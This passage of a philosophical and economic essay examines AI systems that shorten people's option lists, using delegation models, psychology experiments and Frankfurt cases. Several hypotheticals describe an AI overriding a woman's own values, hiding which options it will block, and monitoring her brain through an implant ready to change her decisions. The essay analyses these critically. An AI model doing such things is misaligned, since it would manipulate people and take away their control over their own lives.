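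In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole draw a related distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over the decision). Mara has formal authority over which of the five trades she enters, while the designer has most of the real authority over her occupation.

### When the designer doesn't know what she wants

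In the calculations so far, the designer has an advantage because the designer knows what the chooser wants. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who lacks this knowledge. The status quo is 0, the proposer wants 1, and the chooser wants some point *v* that only she knows. The proposer may offer one option or a list, and the chooser can always refuse and keep the status quo.

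Suppose that *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each party's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what that party wants. The average losses are then as follows.

| What the proposer knows and offers | Proposer's loss | Chooser's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knows *v*, makes the best single offer | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Doesn't know *v*, makes the best single offer (⅔) | 0.407 | 0.037 |
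| Doesn't know *v*, offers everything from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0 |

As in the agenda-setter model, a proposer who knows *v* offers twice *v*, or 1 if that is smaller, and the chooser accepts. If the proposer doesn't know *v*, she might refuse the offer. The best protection against refusal is to let her choose any point between the status quo and the proposer's favourite, which gives her exactly what she wants. Kartik and colleagues show that the proposer can do no better than this when higher values of *v* are no more likely than lower ones, or when the proposer is sufficiently averse to risk. If high values are much more likely, the proposer may do better to offer only 1.

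In this model, the chooser gets a long list because the proposer doesn't know what she wants and fears she will refuse, not out of respect for her. She would lose the long list if the proposer learned to predict her, as an AI might. She also gets a shorter list if her wants are likely to be close to the proposer's, because the proposer then has less reason to fear a refusal.

Kartik and colleagues argue that the person choosing can't always demand all the options, because people often know what they want but depend on someone else to supply it. A manager may lack the time or expertise to find job candidates, and a customer can't buy what the salesperson claims is out of stock.

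### When she can't judge what she is offered

The designer may know more than the chooser about the options themselves. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) consider a proposer who privately sees several policies and puts one forward. In their main example, a policy that gives the proposer *x* gives the responder 2 − *x*, and refusal gives both nothing. *x* varies at random around an average of 1, so a typical policy is good for both, and about 86 per cent of policies benefit the responder.

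If she can never judge a proposal, the proposer picks the policy with the highest *x*. With three policies, the highest *x* averages 1 + ½ + ⅓ ≈ 1.83, which leaves her a small gain, so she should accept. With four, it averages about 2.08, and she should refuse, even though the added policy will probably be good for both of them.

Ali and colleagues then suppose there are eight policies and she has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the proposal. The proposer now puts forward something good for both in about 84 per cent of cases. But she accepts only about 17 per cent of the proposals she can't judge, so about a third of all proposals pass. If someone drew a policy at random instead, his average gain would rise from 0.58 to 0.90, and hers from 0.10 to 1.03.

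A designer whose aims mostly match the chooser's can have a selfish reason to give up the power to select. Letting her choose from a list can help too, but Ali and colleagues find that the list must be broad relative to what the proposer could have offered, and that a narrow list can make acceptance less likely than a single proposal would. Five options out of two hundred looks narrow. The comparison with Mara is loose, since she can probably judge a trade better than their responder can judge a policy. It would fit better if the AI recommended one of five medical treatments that she didn't understand. A perfectly benevolent designer would never cherry-pick, but the chooser could rely on that only if she knew the designer was perfectly benevolent.

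### A designer who wants what is right for her

In the delegation model, a designer who can't see the facts decides which actions to allow, and a chooser who can see them picks one. The designer cares only about getting the right result, but the chooser leans in one direction. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the economist Bengt Holmström introduced this problem in 1977.

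Suppose the AI relents and lets Mara dive. The right depth for her on any day depends on conditions that only she can observe. Depths are measured from 0 to 1, and each is equally likely to be the right one, but Mara always wants to go 0.1 deeper than that. The AI decides which depths her equipment allows. The loss is the square of the difference between the depth she goes to and the right depth.

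If the AI lets her choose freely, she always goes 0.1 too deep, and the loss is 0.01. If the AI sets the depth without seeing the conditions, its best guess is 0.5, and the average loss is 1⁄12 (about 0.083), roughly eight times as large.

The AI can do slightly better by capping her depth at 0.9. When the right depth is below 0.8, she still goes 0.1 too deep. When it is between 0.8 and 1, she stops at 0.9, the average right depth on those days. The shallower days add 0.8 × 0.01 to the average loss and the deeper days add about 0.0007, for a total of about 0.0087. Holmström proved that no other list does better in this setting.

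For an overshoot of *b*, up to one half, the best cap is 1 − *b*, and the loss is *b*² − (4⁄3)*b*³.

| Overshoot | Loss with free choice | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss if the AI decides blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

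If her overshoot is one half, she wants to go to at least 0.5 every day. She will always choose 0.5 from a list that stops there, so the AI might as well decide. If her overshoot is smaller, a well-meaning designer should leave her some choice, and more of it the closer her judgement is to the designer's. By contrast, the proposer who fears refusal offers less choice to people who are likely to agree.

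The best list is a range with a cap only under certain conditions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives these conditions and shows that they hold when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. A list can also hurt the chooser. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) shows that when preferences differ enough, consulting the informed party helps the decision maker and harms the person consulted.

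Suppose, for example, that a cautious diver nearly always wants the middle depth, 0.5, and moves only very slightly from it towards the right depth. If the AI sets 0.5 every day, she is almost content and the AI's loss is 0.083. If the AI allows only 0.25 and 0.75, she picks the one on the side she leans towards, and the AI can infer roughly what the conditions are. The AI's loss falls to about 0.021, but hers rises from almost nothing to about 0.06, so she would rather not have the choice.

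Ball and Gao drop the assumption that the chooser already knows the facts. Their chooser must make an effort to learn them, and the best list may then leave out options in the middle. Suppose Mara could check the conditions before a dive but finds it tedious. If she doesn't check, she goes to 0.6, which is her best guess of 0.5 plus her usual 0.1. With only a cap at 0.9, checking reduces her own average loss by about 0.081. If the AI also removes every depth between 0.4 and 0.8, she loses more by guessing, so she has more reason to check, which now reduces her loss by about 0.115.

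They find that such a gap is part of the best list when the chooser's bias is small enough. In some cases the best list also includes an extreme option that both parties consider too high whatever the facts are. So a designer may leave out the option a person would have picked without thinking in order to make her think. If we judged the list only by how well it served her existing wants, we would miss this purpose, though she might reasonably resent the method.

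If the AI could see the right depth as well as Mara can, it could set that depth each day and the loss would be zero. A list with more than one depth could not do better. In this model, the only reason to give her a choice is that she knows something the designer doesn't. There may be other reasons, such as the value Wall finds in controlling one's own life, but the calculation doesn't include them.

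### What the delegation model leaves out

In the model, Mara's overshoot stays at 0.1 whatever the AI allows. If a cap at 0.9 gradually made her lose interest in deep water, her overshoot would shrink and the AI would see its cap as less and less of a restriction. If she resented the cap and grew more reckless, the AI would have reason to tighten it. The model can't represent either process, and it gives no way to judge whether the change would be good.

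The designer also knows the chooser's bias exactly. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) consider designers who are unsure of that bias and want the list with the best worst-case outcome. They find that this uncertainty can justify allowing more actions, including some that the designer would not want in any circumstances. Such a designer therefore has a reason to leave in some options that look bad, apart from any value that bad options have for autonomy.

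Training places are also limited, and a trade on Mara's list may be one that her neighbour wanted. *Matching with Choice* (2025) studies how to choose which providers to offer each patient when providers have limited capacity. If patients can choose freely, too many of them choose the same providers. Assigning patients without any choice does about as well in the worst case as any fixed rule can, but it does poorly when patients' preferences are uncertain, and allowing some choice can improve on it. Finding the best set of menus is computationally intractable in general, even with only two providers. A short list may therefore be a way of sharing out places, with no judgement about what is good for Mara.

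The most important omission is Mara's own standard. The loss of 0.0087 is measured from the depth that is right by the designer's standard, so the extra 0.1 counts as Mara's mistake. But she may go deeper because she cares more about what is down there and less about the risk. By her own standard, she loses nothing under free choice and about 0.0027 on average under the cap at 0.9. That is twice the designer's gain from the cap, which is about 0.0013, and the ratio is the same for every overshoot up to one half.

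The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either standard. If Mara's extra depth is a known error, as it would be if pressure impaired her judgement, the cap is a sensible precaution. If it reflects what she values, the designer is overriding her values and calling the result more accurate. A designer who sincerely wants the right result for her but treats every disagreement as overshoot will also shorten the list as the disagreement grows, leaving a single item when it reaches one half.

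## Experiments on restricted choice

The delegation model holds Mara's wants fixed, whereas Elster expected wants to adapt to what is available. Psychologists have tested whether they do since the 1950s by changing what people can get, or expect to get, and asking what they like. More recently, researchers have studied how people restrict each other's options, and what happens when an AI restricts them.

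### Warming to what seems likely

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a short survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California. They filled it in during the week before the American presidential election of 2000, the outcome of which none of them could control. Each person received one of five versions, with forecasts ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Every version attributed its forecast to experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within one per cent. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, on a scale from 1 to 9.

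Republicans rated a Bush presidency higher the likelier it seemed, and they also rated a Gore presidency higher when the forecast favoured him. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. They rated Bush slightly higher as his chances rose, though this trend was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .07). The 88 people who belonged to neither party showed no trend. This fits Elster's mechanism, since people who don't care who wins have no frustration to relieve.

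A forecast also tells people what other voters think, and some may have followed the crowd. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 203 Stanford students, who read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. The students rated a large change as more desirable the more likely it was, whether it was an increase or a decrease. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to its rating.

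Some of this may have been learning. If the trustees think a large increase is 80 per cent likely, the university may need the money, which is a reason to mind the increase less.

The students always rated cuts above increases, so by Enoch's standard their preference for lower fees had not adapted. In the election study, too, party affected the ratings far more than the forecast did. The two studies are therefore good evidence that people view an outcome more favourably when they expect it, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse what they used to want if offered it.

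### Final and uncertain restrictions

People sometimes want a thing more because they can't have it, which psychologists call reactance. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm and colleagues, participants choosing a record as a gift rated one of the records as much more desirable once they learned that they could not pick it.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction when they think it is final and resist it when they think it might not take effect. In their first experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it was likely to do so but that a majority of officials still had to vote for the change. The students rated how much they supported lower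 limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

Students who expected a definite change were more favourable to lower limits than those who read nothing more, and those who expected a vote were less favourable. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often, with standardised coefficients of 0.41 for the definite change and −0.40 for the vote.

A law that is certain to take effect might look like a better law, because nobody seems to oppose it. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues ran a second study in which 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the ban was certain, those who read about the American ban said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than did those who read about the Indian one. When the ban might fail, those who read about the American ban said it mattered more, whether the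 chance of failure was quite small or reasonable. If people had only been judging the merits of the law, its location should have made little difference.

The groups were small, about 25 people each in the first study and 32 in the second, and some differences only just reached significance. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise every final restriction, such as a government's announcement that it will arrange all marriages from now on.

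The results are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In the election and tuition studies, people came to view likely outcomes more favorably even though none was certain. In the phone study, a very likely ban made people more resistant. One possible explanation is that a phone ban forbids something people now do, whereas an election result or a higher fee does not. In that case Mara would be more like the drivers than the voters, at least if she already dives.

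Laurin later reported three field studies in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, covering a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In each case, people rationalised the change more once it had taken effect than when they were only expecting it.

If Laurin and colleagues are right, how content people are with a list depends partly on whether they think it can change. If the AI tells Mara that it will never offer diving, she may soon stop minding, but if it tells her that it will reconsider next year, she may want to dive more than she did before she saw the list. A designer who wanted to avoid complaints would therefore have a reason to present every list as permanent, even though a list under review is better for her. Reactance also makes complaints slightly weaker evidence against a list. Mara's complaint would still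 show that she wants to dive, but it might make her desire seem stronger than it is.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

Brehm had earlier studied how choosing affects people's tastes. In experiments based on his 1956 design, people rank a set of items, such as fifteen art prints, and then choose between two they ranked close together, such as the seventh and the ninth. Then they rank all fifteen again. The print they chose tends to move up and the one they rejected tends to move down. Psychologists usually explained this "spreading" by cognitive dissonance. They thought that choosing one print made it uncomfortable to think well of the other, so people adjusted their tastes to fit their choice.

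In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that the method can produce spreading even if nobody's tastes change. Rankings and choices are both imperfect measures of what someone likes. If a person ranks one print seventh and another ninth, then chooses the seventh, she probably does prefer it. If she chooses the ninth, her first ranking may have been a mistake.

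An invented example shows how this creates the effect. Suppose half of a large group really prefer carpentry to nursing, the other half prefer nursing, and their preferences never change. Each time they rank or choose, there is a three in four chance that they go by their real preference. The table follows the people who initially ranked carpentry first.

| What they do next | Share of them | Share who rank carpentry first the second time |
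|---|---|---|
| Choose carpentry | 62.5% | 70% |
| Choose nursing | 37.5% | 50% |
| Control group, who never choose | – | 62.5% |

Researchers who compared choosers with a control group commonly left out the people who chose the option they had ranked lower, about a quarter of participants on average. In the example, this leaves the people in the top row, of whom 70 per cent still rank carpentry first, against 62.5 per cent of the control group. The difference arises only because the researchers removed the people least likely to prefer carpentry, though it looks as if choosing made people fonder of it.

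Chen and Risen tested their objection by having people rank the items twice before choosing. They still found spreading, which the choice could not have caused because people had not yet made it.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be recovered. The size of the problem depends on how researchers measure the change. If researchers in the example included everyone and measured how far each person's chosen trade had risen and her rejected trade had fallen, the average would be exactly zero, because the people who chose nursing and now rank it first would cancel out those who chose carpentry and now rank it second.

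Researchers can avoid this flaw by comparing people who choose after the first ranking but before the second with people who choose only after both. Sorting people by their choices then distorts both groups in the same way, so any extra spreading in the group that chose earlier must come from choosing. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined studies without the flaw and concluded that choosing itself changes preferences.

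Other researchers have removed the link between choice and taste. In some experiments, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that a computer showed them too briefly to see, when the computer was picking at random. They still came to rate the "chosen" destination higher. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, are unconvinced by such studies because the choices were hypothetical, the options were vague, and the researchers had to deceive the participants.

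Their own experiment used lotteries that paid real money. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and a randomly assigned alternative that was either plainly better or plainly worse. Nearly everyone could be expected to take the better lottery, so the random assignment determined who chose the target and who rejected it. Each participant then chose between the target and a new lottery with different advantages. People who had chosen the target the first time picked it about as often as people who had rejected it. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also reports no effect of choosing in another experiment, where participants explicitly compared the items.

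These findings may be compatible. Choosing seems to slightly change how people rate things they have no firm view about, such as a holiday in a place they know only by name. There is little evidence that it changes what they do when the options are clear and involve real money. But Alós-Ferrer and Granic deliberately made the first choice easy, and they leave open whether a hard choice, in which each option has something the other lacks, would change people's preferences. Choosing an occupation is usually hard in this way.

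Feeling free to refuse something is unlikely to be a strong cause of attachment to it, at least in a brief task. If it were, a designer could bind Mara to carpentry more firmly by letting her choose it than by assigning it to her. Dissonance researchers had long believed that this freedom mattered, because people who wrote an essay against their own opinion seemed to change their minds more when they felt free to decline. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) describes a test by 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Students who had a choice about writing the essay changed their attitudes no more than students who had none.

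None of the free-choice experiments tests sour grapes directly. They measure whether people think less of an option they could have had and turned down, whereas the fox thinks less of one he could never reach. If choosing does have an effect, it would make Mara like carpentry more and like nursing, which was also on her list, less. It would not explain her opinion of diving, which was not on the list. The election, tuition and driving studies are closer to her situation, but they provide little evidence that anyone's ranking changed.

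### People who draw up lists for others

The models in the previous section take the designer's aims as given and do not show what people do when they can design a list.

In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), the economists Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels asked some participants, whom they called choice architects, to decide which options other participants would have. The options were sums of money payable at different dates, such as less money soon or more money later. The architects often removed the earlier payments, even when they could have given advice instead, and believed that this made the choosers better off.

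Behavioural economists usually defend this kind of interference by arguing that many people overvalue money they can have today and later regret taking it, so removing the temptation can help them get what they themselves want. But this defence applies only when some of the money is available immediately. The architects also removed the impatient options when every payment lay in the future, which this defence does not explain.

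The three economists considered two explanations for the architects' choices. One is that people remove the options they would struggle to resist themselves, as a former smoker might keep cigarettes out of a friend's house. The other is that people want others to choose in line with the ideals they hold for themselves. The architects' behaviour fitted the second explanation. Their choices also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported, so the behaviour probably wasn't just a response to an unfamiliar laboratory task.

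A human designer might have removed diving from Mara's list because they had tried it, found it hard to give up and wanted to spare her the same trouble. Another might have removed it because they had never wanted to dive and thought sensible people do not. Both would sincerely say they were acting for her good. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels give us reason to think the second designer is more typical. In the terms of the delegation model, the second designer mistakes a difference in values for an overshoot.

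This is also a reason to doubt that good intentions make a list good. The architects gained nothing by restricting the choosers and thought they were helping. To judge whether a list suited Mara, we would learn much more from how far its designer's ideals differ from hers than from whether the designer meant well.

### An AI that shortens the list

For *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people to play a computer game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of a hundred tiles, some of them burning. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one tile, and the other fires may spread to neighbouring tiles. A fire that the player doesn't put out burns itself out after three steps. The aim is to have as many healthy tiles as possible when the last fire is gone.

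The researchers trained an AI to score each burning tile by how useful it would be to put it out. They rescaled the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A number between 0 and 1, called ε, sets how far below the best score a tile can be and still be on the player's list:

tile *a* is on the list if *q*(*a*) ≥ 1 − ε, where *q*(*a*) is its rescaled score.

(The system also adds a small random amount to every score but the highest. Without it, the list could change abruptly after a tiny change in ε, which would make it harder to search efficiently for the best value.)

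Suppose four tiles are burning, with scores of 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0. If we ignore the random part, the player may choose from the following tiles.

| ε | Tiles on the list |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only the best one |
| 0.1 | The two that score 1 and 0.95 |
| 0.5 | The three that score 1, 0.95 and 0.6 |
| 1 | All four |

So ε sets the AI's tolerance, not the length of the list. If the scores had been 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, a player with ε = 0.1 would have had only one tile to choose from. The list gets longer when the AI rates several moves about equally and shorter when one stands out. The game fades the excluded tiles, and the player can't select them.

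Players did best when ε was between about 0.08 and 0.12. In that range, their average reward was 29.65 per cent higher than that of people who played with every tile available, and 2.31 per cent higher than that of the AI playing alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost to the fire, so a higher reward means fewer tiles lost. If people playing alone lost 100 tiles, players with the best list would lose about 70 and the AI alone about 72.

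Nearly all the improvement over unaided players therefore came from the AI, and the players' own choices added about two tiles in a hundred. That smaller gain is less certain because the researchers tried dozens of values of ε and picked the best after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. With ε = 0 the AI in effect plays alone, and with ε = 1 the player does, so the best value of ε could not do worse on average than either.

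Mara's designer steered her into carpentry by listing it with four trades she liked less. Straitouri and colleagues' system instead offers only moves that the AI rates almost as highly as its top choice, so players do choose, but only among moves that differ little by the AI's standard. This is harmless in the game because the players also want to save the forest, and the top tenth of them earned double pay for doing it well. If the designer and the chooser disagreed about what mattered, the same rule would remove the options that the chooser valued and the designer didn't.

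Straitouri and colleagues recorded the state of the game, the players' moves and their rewards, but did not ask the players whether they minded having fewer moves to choose from.

### How it feels to have one option, or two

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 participants supervise a delivery drone that flew by itself. Participants watched ten videos of about forty seconds, each ending with the drone in trouble, for example from strong wind or a low battery. They then had seven seconds to pick an action, such as flying higher or landing at once. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six possible actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

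In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. People with one option could not fail unless they ran out of time. In the groups with two or four options, the other options were the wrong answers that people had given most often in an earlier study. In the tenth round no action worked, so that everyone would experience at least one crash.

Participants with a single option felt less autonomous than those in every other group. They rated statements such as "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently" on a seven-point scale. Felt autonomy did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. The single-option group also found the work less meaningful than the groups with two and six options. Its members chose faster and saved far more drones, as expected, since their only option was the correct one.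 Enjoyment of the task did not depend on the number of options.

The difference in felt autonomy grew after the first round. The table shows the gap between each group and the single-option group, in points on the seven-point scale, as estimated from Faas and colleagues' statistical model.

| Options available | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 9 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
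| Two | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Four | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Six | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The gaps after the first round were too small to be statistically significant. The gap then roughly doubled or more for people with four or six options and stayed large. It shrank again after the fifth round for people with two options, so two may not be quite as good as six in the long run. Faas and colleagues chose a sample size that would detect medium differences, so they could easily have missed a small one between the groups with two and six options.

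Even so, the result should worry anyone who wants to judge a list by how free people feel. The second option in the two-option group was always wrong, so it gave people no new way to succeed, and the researchers had picked it because people tend to fall for it. Adding it lowered the share of drones that people saved, but they felt about as autonomous as people who had all six actions. If this held more generally, a designer who had decided that Mara should be a carpenter could offer her carpentry and one poor alternative, and she would feel nearly as free as she would with a much longer list.

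A more favourable reading is that the people with two options may have felt autonomous because they really were using their judgement to tell a right answer from a wrong one, while the single-option group only had to press a button. This agrees with Wall's view that people benefit from turning down a bad option, but it gives no reason to think that felt autonomy measures the quality of the options.

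Among people with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous also saved more drones. Faas and colleagues take this as a reason for designers to care about autonomy. But saving drones may also have made people feel more autonomous, because participants learned after every round whether their choice had saved the drone, and someone who keeps succeeding is likely to feel in control.

Neither experiment tests a list that leaves out the right answer. Faas and colleagues' simulated AI was never wrong about which action to keep, and they note that the benefit of restricting people to one action depends strongly on how accurate the AI is. A person given a single option has to repeat any mistake the AI makes, while a person given two or four may avoid it, but only if they include a better option.

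More recently, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied how much control people want to give an AI. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, they measured the values of 121 people and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One recommended what the participant's values favoured but for reasons she ranked lower, another gave reasons she ranked higher but recommended the opposite choice, and the third matched her on both. When choosing which adviser to ask, participants most often chose the one that shared their reasons but disagreed with their decision (40 per cent of choices).

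When people were asked about new tasks, they turned down all three advisers 12 per cent of the time if the adviser would only be consulted, and 38 per cent of the time if it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical and none of the advisers shortened anyone's list, but the finding about reasons may carry over to lists. Mara might accept a list without diving if the AI left it out for a reason she cares about, such as her heart defect, but object to the same list if the AI left it out because diving has low status.

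### Forty minutes and a lifetime

The typical participant spent 40 minutes on the drone experiment. Short experiments like this can establish causes because the researchers randomly assign the lists of options. Nothing else differed between the groups, so we can be fairly confident that having a single option made people feel less autonomous. A survey of people who have lived with different lists could not show this as clearly.

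The effects over years are much harder to predict. The gap in felt autonomy grew during the drone experiment, so it might keep growing. Laurin and colleagues' results suggest instead that people who see no prospect of a longer list will come to accept the one they have. Both could be true at different stages. People might resent a short list for a few months and then stop noticing it, in which case a 40-minute experiment would detect only the resentment.

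The participants' goal, saving a forest, was also settled before they began. Mara's list matters partly because her occupation will affect what she cares about, whom she meets and what she thinks she is good at. A game in which everyone wants the same thing can show whether a shorter list helps people get it, but not whether the list has changed what they want.

Participants in the AI experiments could always see the options they weren't allowed to choose, faded or greyed out, so these experiments bear on Mara's case if she knows that the AI withheld diving. Lena has never heard of diving, and researchers cannot raise children with only a few options to see how they turn out, so evidence about people like her has to come from places where options opened up or closed for other reasons.

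A longer experiment on adults would be feasible. A college could decide by lottery which new students choose from two hundred courses and which from only five, then open every course to everyone after a year. This would be a version of Elster's test of sending the farm labourer back to the farm. If the students with the short list stuck to their five subjects more often than the others did, they might have learned to value those subjects or merely grown used to them. Their opinion of the courses they couldn't take would be more revealing, because they would know no more about those courses than other students who hadn't taken them. If they still thought less of the courses than those other students did, sour grapes would be the most likely explanation.

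## Controllers who never have to act

Suppose the AI shows Mara all two hundred occupations and tells her to choose one. It has privately decided to stop her if she tries to enter any occupation other than the five trades on her old list. She considers the full range, including diving, and picks carpentry because she likes working with wood, so the AI never has to stop her.

She believes she has two hundred options, but she still has only five. Her liking for carpentry can't have adapted to a restriction she doesn't know about. She got her favourite of all two hundred, yet she could not have become a diver. Philosophers have mostly discussed such cases in terms of moral responsibility, or whether it is appropriate to praise or blame someone for what she did. Responsibility differs from autonomy, but both depend on whether an action is the person's own, so some of the arguments carry over.

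### The locked room

In 1689 John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with a person he longs to see. He wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays, not knowing that he couldn't leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, Locke understood liberty as a power to do an action or refrain from it as one's own mind decides. He therefore held that the man stays voluntarily but is not free to go. Olsaretti says much the same of Wendy in her fenced city.

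If the man is responsible for staying, he is responsible for something he could not have avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) distinguishes his staying in the room from his deciding to stay. He couldn't have avoided staying because the door was locked, and it is unclear whether anyone should hold him responsible for that. He does seem responsible for deciding to stay, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door.

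Mara is in the same position if the AI controls only the training places. She could have decided to become a diver, and the AI would have turned her down only once she applied. She could have decided on any of 199 other careers, though she could have entered only four of them.

Mara chose carpentry and so did not become a diver, but she may be responsible only for the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who sees a man being robbed and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble, unaware that every phone in the city is out of order. He seems responsible for not trying to call, but not for failing to call. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza once concluded that people are responsible for not doing something only if they could have done it, even if responsibility for an action requires no alternative. They later withdrew the claim, and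 others think that responsibility requires alternatives either for both actions and omissions or for neither. In a simple case like Bob's, though, it is hard to hold him responsible for failing to call. If Mara later regrets that she never became a diver, the AI cannot truthfully tell her that she could have been one.

### Black and Jones

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, looked for an example in which even the decision had no alternative. He wanted to refute the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have acted differently. Frankfurt thinks people believe this principle because they have coercion and hypnosis in mind, where whatever leaves a person no alternative also makes him act. But something can remove a person's alternatives without having any part in what he does.

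Frankfurt begins with a man called Jones who has already decided to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. The threat would have been enough to make Jones do it, but he acts on his earlier decision and not out of fear, so he seems fully responsible. A critic could say that Jones had an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty.

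Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing and is an excellent judge of what people are about to decide. If Black saw that Jones was going to decide differently, he would use whatever it took to leave Jones no alternative, such as hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. But Black prefers not to show his hand, and he never has to, because Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants. The argument then runs as follows:

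1. Because Black is ready to step in, Jones cannot decide or do anything except what Black wants.
2. Black does nothing, so Jones decides and acts exactly as he would have without Black, and for the same reasons.
3. If a circumstance plays no part in explaining why a person acted, it makes no difference to his responsibility for the act.
4. Jones would have been responsible for the act if Black had not been there.
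5. So Jones is responsible for something he could not have avoided, and the principle is false.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Frankfurt defends it by asking why a fact should count in judging a person if it helps explain neither what made him act nor what else he might have done. He would replace the principle with a weaker one, that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. He includes "only" because he thinks people may well be responsible when they acted partly because they had no alternative but also did what they really wanted to do.

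The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less far-fetched equivalent of Black, from Fischer and Ravizza. A learner driver steers right, as her instructor wants. The instructor has dual controls and would have turned the car right if the learner had not. Frankfurt notes that a machine could do Black's job. Suppose that the AI watches Mara's brain through an implant, ready to change her mind if she is about to decide on anything outside the five trades, and that she decides on carpentry without any intervention. By Frankfurt's reasoning, she is as responsible for her decision as she would be without the implant.

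She also passes Colburn's test, because an influence that never operates cannot explain her commitments. Wall's view of her autonomy is less favourable, since in his example a chooser who unknowingly picked the only available option felt, on finding out, that his choice had lacked something. Frankfurt and Wall can both be right. The implant does not change who made the decision or why, which is what matters for praise and blame, but with it in place her deliberation could not have led to a choice the AI disapproved of.

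### What Jones could still have done

Some defenders of the principle reply that Jones did have an alternative. He could not have avoided doing what Black wanted, but he could have avoided doing it *on his own*, in which case Black would have made him do it. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and denies that they can explain why Jones is responsible. If Black had stepped in, he would have been controlling Jones, so the supposed alternative is something that would have happened to Jones, not something he would have done. Other philosophers answer that even this thin alternative is enough, because it indicates that nothing had determined Jones to act as he did.

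The flicker may save the principle, but it wouldn't help Mara. With the implant in place, she will become a carpenter either by her own decision or by the AI's. A designer who counted these as two options would be padding the list, as in the example of the red and blue uniforms.

A different defence relies on general abilities. A healthy driver stranded in the wilderness without a car still has the skill to drive. Likewise, Black has not touched Jones's mind, so Jones keeps his general ability to decide otherwise, and perhaps responsibility requires no more than that. Mara also keeps the ability to weigh diving against carpentry. This is a good reason to regard her as a competent chooser with the mental abilities that Raz requires, but it does not add any options to her list.

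### How Black knows

The philosophers Robert Kane and David Widerker raised a more serious objection about how Black knows when to act. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always have twitched when he was about to decide on one thing, and never when he was about to decide on the other, so Black watches for the twitch. Kane and Widerker ask whether such a sign guarantees what Jones will decide.

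If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, earlier events settled that decision. Libertarians about free will think that nobody is responsible for a decision that earlier events fully determined, so they will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after Black saw the sign. So either Jones is not clearly responsible or he had a real alternative, and the example does not refute the principle in either case.

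Fischer (2000), in *The Significance of Free Will by Robert Kane*, admits that his earlier confidence about such cases may have been "youthful optimism", though he still thinks they can work. Frankfurt's defenders have tried several repairs:

- They can accept that the sign settles the decision. Even if Jones is then not responsible, Black is not the reason, since he did nothing. The alternatives that Black removed would still be irrelevant.
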